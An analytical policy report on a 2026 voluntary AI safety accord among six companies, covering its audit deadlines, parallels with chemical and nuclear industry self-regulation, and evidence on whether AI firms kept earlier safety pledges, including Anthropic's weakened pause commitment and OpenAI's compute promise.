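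The signatories chose no common auditor or method, as Business Standard noted, so two companies might report clean audits based on entirely different tests. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, complained in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that they also left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and gave no way to measure either. Several of the companies had already been more exact in their own safety frameworks.

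The promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices could fill some of these gaps. The six companies could agree on a shared test, or on a list of records that every auditor must see. They might instead settle for what the least careful company already does. Competition law also complicates the meetings. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. Companies worried about such suits will be tempted to keep their standards general.

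The sentence saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" does not commit any signatory to support a bill. The companies that made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 treated regulation as something to expect. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They also promised that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models, attacking them to find weaknesses.

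AI Central argues that the sentence on legislation gives the signatories a commercial advantage. If Congress wrote the four layers into law, the signatories would have drafted the rules and would already comply with them, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and committees. That is a fair concern about detailed rules, but any developer could comply cheaply with a law as loose as the accord. A greater risk is that Congress would accept the loose version as sufficient.

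### The dates added in December

The September text had no deadlines. The White House added several in a 3 December statement, quoted by CNA and by Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed in December | What the September text contained |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | The team, with no date |
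| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | An auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, with no date |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | The controls themselves, with no date |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | A promise to meet and establish standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the accord | The committee, with no date |

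The dates let outsiders check parts of the accord for the first time. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer will be informative. The roadmap is also the first thing the companies have agreed to announce. Once a committee has to review compliance, somebody inside each company must decide what the accord requires.

The December wording is weaker in one respect. The companies had already said they were committed to having controls against unintended hacking, but they now promise to announce a plan for them. That may simply be realistic, because such controls take time to build, but it suggests that some of the companies do not yet have everything they agreed to in September.

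The deadlines also mean that an auditor hired by 31 December may have no minimum standards to audit against until a month later. The quoted passages leave open who will write those standards, whether all six companies will share them and whether anyone outside the companies will read them.

### The June order and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump had taken a different approach nearly four months before the accord, when he signed an order in early June on the cyber risks of frontier AI. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise the government to require a licence or advance clearance for a new model.

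WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, described ways the government could still pressure developers despite the voluntary wording. The president can still demand information about commercial capabilities that affect national security, and the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require such information from AI developers. The order's limits also do not mention export controls, which could apply to a model the government singles out for its cyber capabilities. Developers therefore have some reason to cooperate before they are compelled to.

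Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposed that officials publish a threshold of capability or computing power, so that developers could tell whether a review applied to them. The government could still keep the tests secret.

Under the June framework, officials review a model before release, and the accord puts an auditor inside the company, but neither the order nor the accord links the officials to the auditor. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. If auditors sent their findings to the officials who review models before release, those officials would have evidence not selected by the developer, though they still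 could not stop the release.

On 4 October, Trump announced a third step, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Crowell & Moring report that the group has 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' January deadlines. The report would be a natural place to record which companies had met those deadlines, although there is no public sign that anyone has asked for that.

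According to AI Central, Ferguson has publicly described the labs' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors by raising the cost of compliance. He may therefore doubt the companies' claims about their own safety, but he is also unlikely to ask for stricter audits.

### The case for self-policing and the case against it

Trump thinks the companies have enough reason to behave well. On the day of the signing, he said "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". Zuckerberg called the companies' commitment to controls and audits "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence.

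The National Law Review argues that AI companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has responded to complaints about enforcement by saying that security laws would punish companies that neglect problems.

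The argument about knowledge is a good reason to let companies choose their own tests, since a test Congress wrote into law in June might be useless by December. But it is not a reason to keep the results private. Safety advocates also reply to Sacks that the laws he has in mind apply only after the damage is done.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, made much the same complaint about the scope and scale of their oversight in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blamed the race between developers for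 unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. In his view, only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race will reduce the risk.

The signatories' own earlier statements are some of the critics' best evidence. About two weeks before the signing, Amodei had called for regulation of every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators. The accord commits them to less. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Much of what the companies promised might therefore have happened without the accord.

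Trump could penalise the companies informally, because they want his goodwill on data centres and chip exports, but his public statements make that threat hard to believe. On the day he signed, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. Voters might apply more pressure than the president, since 73 per cent of respondents to a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

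### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical manufacturers feared new laws and wanted to recover public trust. The Canadian industry started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and by the end of the decade the main American trade association required its members to join. Members promised to follow common principles and codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. In its early years, the American programme required no outside audits and had no explicit penalty for members that fell behind.

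In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants must report by law and adjusted for differences such as size. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, poor performers could join for the reputation and leave the hard work to others.

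Their comparison cannot completely separate the programme's effect from other differences between the two groups. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than similar plants, but had fewer accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. AI companies have a similar reason to put protecting their customers' data ahead of preventing rare catastrophes.

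The nuclear industry got better results from a body that also works largely in private. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn how their peers have done. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. The drop was not all due to INPO, because federal regulation also became much stricter after the accident.

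INPO's persuasion sometimes failed. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its managers changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Even with a regulator behind it, the system could miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented.

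INPO had this support mainly because of the origins and risks of nuclear power. Nuclear technology came out of a weapons programme, and Congress required federal licences for civilian reactors from the start, so a plant that loses the regulator's confidence can lose its income. Ordinary insurers would not carry the whole risk of a reactor, so the operators formed a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all operators share the cost of a major accident at any one of them. Each company therefore had a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants. Most were local monopolies at the time, so they could share what they knew without losing customers.

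Chemical companies also had regulators, but those agencies enforced their own rules, not the Responsible Care codes, so a member that ignored a code did not risk its operating licence. The companies competed for the same customers, and their plants made thousands of different products, which made it hard to grade every plant on the same scale. Insurers could set each company's premium separately and had little reason to rely on a trade association's programme.

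Like the reactor operators, the accord's signatories are few, and a disaster at one would probably lead to voter anger and new laws affecting all of them. In most other respects they are closer to the chemical companies. They compete fiercely, no mutual insurer looks at their audits, and the June order rules out a licence that anyone could suspend. The accord would also be harder to study than Responsible Care. King and Lenox needed the toxic-release reports that federal law required from plants to show that Responsible Care's members were lagging. The accord creates no comparable public record.

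## How AI companies kept their earlier pledges

Researchers who want to know whether AI companies kept their earlier pledges have to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Three sets of pledges

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed commitments through their own industry alliance.

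| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 17 |
| Testing | Attack models to find weaknesses, with outside experts taking part | Assess severe risks before and during use | Attack models to find weaknesses before each release or update |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model within scope | A safety framework | Safety measures, and each model's abilities and limits |
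| When to stop | No promise | If safeguards cannot keep a risk below the company's own limit | No promise |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None |

In the 2023 White House text, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released. A company had therefore promised nothing about testing a new model that was slightly weaker than a rival's best released one.

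The Seoul signatories made the strongest written pledges, though each company could choose what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each had to state that level and promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded it.

The Chinese companies promised to put a named leader in charge of safety, protect their training data and look for flaws in their infrastructure, according to the English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the wording was identical to that of the Seoul commitments, but that the Chinese text did not share their focus on red lines. He attributes this to Beijing wanting to signal support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

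The Chinese alliance takes guidance from the industry ministry, and its 2019 and 2020 recommendations later formed the basis of rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Chinese companies therefore had some reason to treat the pledge as a sign of what the law would later require.

### Scores from public evidence

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

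The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Some details |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got the points anyway |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
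| Research risks to society | 55% | Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power |
| Share information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only two covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens to understand AI |
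| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The commitment to protect weights ranks last on both of the averages the study gives for it, which differ because the study scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in one place and at 100 per cent in another.

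A low score for security does not prove that security was poor. The companies had promised to publish evidence on only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. Describing defences in detail would also help thieves, so some companies that scored zero may have had good security and sensibly kept the details private.

Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is, because the company writes the documents and decides what to leave out. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, and they gave credit for a helpful step even if other conduct contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

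Eight of the companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the scorers disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers wanted more than public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't say whether these covered its AI systems. Anthropic's account is easier to check because it lists each promise next to what the company has done about it.

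The study measures compliance but provides little evidence of whether signing changed what the companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody applied the same 30 indicators to the companies before they signed, or to similar companies that never signed.

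### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Soon afterwards, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, showed that 11 of the 20 signatories had done so, including ten of the original 16. The four later signatories, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed only three days before the summit (MLex, 2025).

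By December 2025 the total had risen by one, to 12, including Nvidia's framework. METR still found no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so they could meet the deadline without publishing anything new. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit. They might have done so eventually without a pledge, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. This is better evidence that a pledge affected what companies did than anything in the scores for the White House commitments.

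Publishing a framework was only part of the commitment. xAI met the deadline with a draft that promised a revised version within three months, but the revision took about six. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

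At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to tests before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent conduct, but it grades nine companies on their safety practices whether or not the companies had promised them. Seven outside experts gave the grades, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

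| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Mistral still had not published a safety framework 17 months after the Seoul deadline. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's, the best grade among the nine companies was D+. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

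The index is a poor guide to whether a company kept its pledges. xAI failed even though it had published a framework, while Z.ai had not published one and scored slightly higher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Another is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in 2025.

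Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It publishes its model weights, so its customers can adjust the models and add their own safety controls. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral's objection to some of the grades is reasonable, but it does not explain the missing framework, because Meta wrote one while also publishing model weights.

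The grades for the Chinese companies should be interpreted cautiously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories of the Chinese commitments disclosed how they had carried them out. But no independent study seems to have scored compliance with each commitment, so there is little basis for saying the Chinese companies kept their promises better or worse than the American ones.

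### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google had promised the White House it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new model within scope, but it released this one without a report.

When journalists asked why, Google said the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the details when the model became generally available. On 16 April, three weeks after the release, it published a six-page report. Outside experts called the report thin, partly because it left out results of the tests for dangerous capabilities under Google's own safety framework.

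The results Google later published showed that the model had not reached any of the framework's danger levels, but had reached the early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Users and officials would have wanted to know that in March. The model became generally available only in June, so if Google had published nothing until then, the public would have used it for almost three months without a report.

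In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI institute, had examined the model.

It is hard to say whether Google broke its 2023 pledge, because the text sets no deadline for a report and does not define a public release. Google can argue that a report three weeks after release was enough, and that an experimental release did not count. The second argument is weak, because a product that anyone can use is public whatever its maker calls it. The first is stronger, but a report that arrives after millions of people may have used a model has lost much of its purpose. A promise to publish on the day of release would have ruled out both arguments.

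The case also shows how quickly a good score can go out of date. Wang and colleagues had given Google the point for reporting safety evaluations, based on evidence that ended less than three months before the Gemini release.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team and hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years. This pledge was separate from the commitments OpenAI made to the White House that month, and it was unusual in specifying an amount.

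Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to a fifth of the computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. That summer, after a group of US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not only one team. Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources to safety.

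Altman's version differs from the original pledge in how much computing power it promises and what work it covers. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later. Under the original, a fifth of what it had "secured to date" would be 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total. Under Altman's version, a fifth of everything would be 200 units. But his version covers any work that OpenAI calls safety, which could include filters that stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers. Leike's team worked on a much narrower problem and might have got nothing from it.

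Nobody outside OpenAI can check either version, because the company doesn't appear to have published how much computing power it had in July 2023, how much it has given to safety since, or which projects it counts. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could say it still has time. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI gave the team less computing power than most readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected, but those sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team.

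The pledge gave a number, but it also needed a definition of safety work and a schedule. An annual figure from an outside auditor would have exposed a shortfall within a year. Without that figure, the public learned of the problem only because Leike resigned and spoke about it.

### Which promises the companies kept

The companies mostly kept promises that required little of them, that outsiders could see, or that matched what they were already doing. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. All of them joined a forum, and safety frameworks were already routine at the leading laboratories. The companies did worse at giving governments private information and access to models, and at providing computing power for research that might not help their next product.

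However, companies also failed to keep some promises that were cheap and visible. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws, although such schemes are common in the software industry and companies have good reason to advertise them. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which takes little more than a website and some staff. Commercial benefit may explain the results better than cost, because companies gain customers by announcing what a model can do but gain few by publishing its limits or paying outsiders to find its flaws.

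The data are too weak to confirm either explanation. Scores based on public documents favor promises that companies keep in public view, even if the companies worked equally hard on the others. No study has measured what each promise cost. The companies also differ greatly in size and business, and several of the 16 built no frontier models, so a low score may only mean that a promise did not suit the company. The Gemini and OpenAI cases, like most of the five cases between governments, became well known because something went wrong.

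A better test would compare the same companies just before and after a promise took effect. For the accord, a researcher could ask each of the six companies whether it has an outside auditor and what records that auditor can see, once before the 31 December deadline and again in January.

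## What happened to pledges when competitors pressed

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic published each version and a log of changes, so outsiders can follow this pledge more closely than most.

### One pledge, from 2023 to 2026

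Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, based loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. The company committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

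Under its 2023 text, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines, but left other companies' language models out of the comparison. Anthropic therefore could not justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

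| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What a careless rival changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When the safeguards for the next level were not ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training needed stricter security than Anthropic had | Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations, both defined by what rivals are doing | In a close race, it removes the promise to delay |
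| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | In the same two situations, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others | The same as in version 3.0 |

Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic did this, it would also have to acknowledge how large the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

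Anthropic does not appear to have used this exit. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge based on what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had forced it to.

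Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Such a model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

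Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each three months from a highly capable model, and only one of the rivals has adequate safeguards. Anthropic has no lead and one rival is unsafe, so neither promise requires Anthropic to delay, though people worry most about this kind of race. The burden of proof has also shifted, because in 2023 Anthropic had to pause unless its own safeguards were ready, and now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about other companies.

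Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does add some transparency. Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to grade itself against published safety goals, though it says these goals "are not hard commitments". An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the log in a later edition of the policy.

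### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post on the day it took effect. First, the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report Anthropic cited by the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

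Executives put more weight on competition when they spoke to journalists. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks that Futurism quoted. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that a company statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulators.

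Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. A May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, had already accused the company of retreating. That March, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply for the first time, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question.

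Anthropic can fairly answer a charge of technical breach by saying that it followed its own rules for changing the policy, which required board approval and publication. But that doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise. A pledge to pause is meant for times when pausing would hurt the company, so it gives outsiders very little assurance if the company can repeal it as such a time approaches.

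Anthropic had already considered the argument about competitors in 2023 and rejected it as an excuse. By 2026 the company had met stronger competition and less help from governments than it had hoped for, and its original position had become harder to hold.

Still, the pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it led the company to develop filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. GovAI, an AI policy research group, adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic described the cost of its own safeguards as reasonable. George Downs and his co-authors would have predicted that the company would keep the pledge while doing so was easy, then revise it when it threatened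 to require a large change from what the company would have done anyway.

### How clauses about rivals can lower everyone's safeguards

OpenAI wrote a similar exit clause into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It may reduce its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical capability creates a new one. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It may then reduce its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, summarised these conditions, and Fortune (2025) reported that the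 clause drew immediate criticism.

A less conspicuous allowance in the framework lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have already released when they judge whether the company's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has not promised to announce when this changes a decision.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta included no such explicit condition in its framework from the same month, but it promised to stop development only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival has released a model that can do the same, Meta's model is no longer unique, so Meta's limit could loosen without any change to the framework's text.

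Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, since a company gains little safety by refusing to sell what anyone can get elsewhere, but they become more dangerous in combination. Suppose an expert rates three companies' safeguards at 90, 80 and 70 out of 100, and a fourth company, which has promised nothing, releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated at 40. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other three could each drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fourth. If they all did, the average across the four companies would fall from 70 to about 41, although nobody had broken a promise.

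OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent a fall that large, but companies judge their own changes one at a time. If four companies each regard a 5 per cent increase in the existing risk as too small to matter, and each makes one such change in turn, total risk rises by about 22 per cent. After three such changes each, it is up by 80 per cent, because every company measured its latest change against a baseline that the others had already raised.

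Even if no company is careless, misjudging a rival could start the same process. Two developers might both have safeguards that deserve a score of 80, but neither can see all of the other's, and each underestimates the other by ten points. The first sees 70 and lowers its own safeguards to 71. The second then sees 61 and lowers its own to 62. OpenAI's duties to confirm the facts and share its evidence are meant to prevent this. They are the most valuable part of its clause, and Anthropic's 2025 footnote had no equivalent.

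So far this danger is mostly theoretical, since OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause. Clauses about rivals can also raise standards. In its version 3.0, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model for this.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition always won, companies would not have slowed down alone in the summer and autumn of 2026. Several did.

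| Company | What it gave up | For how long | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Part of its work on Astra, then an unreleased model | Until its safeguards were ready; release began on 3 September | A pledge, soon after an incident |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | An incident and the test results for Astra |
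| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards | Further incidents |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date when the news broke | Internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Incidents |
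| Meta, by mid-September | An earlier release of a Muse model | Unclear | Its own concerns about safety and security |

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is the best evidence that a pledge changed what a company did. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow its work on Astra until those safeguards were in place, and quoted a White House official as saying that the company had told the administration voluntarily. The delay may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability,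 according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

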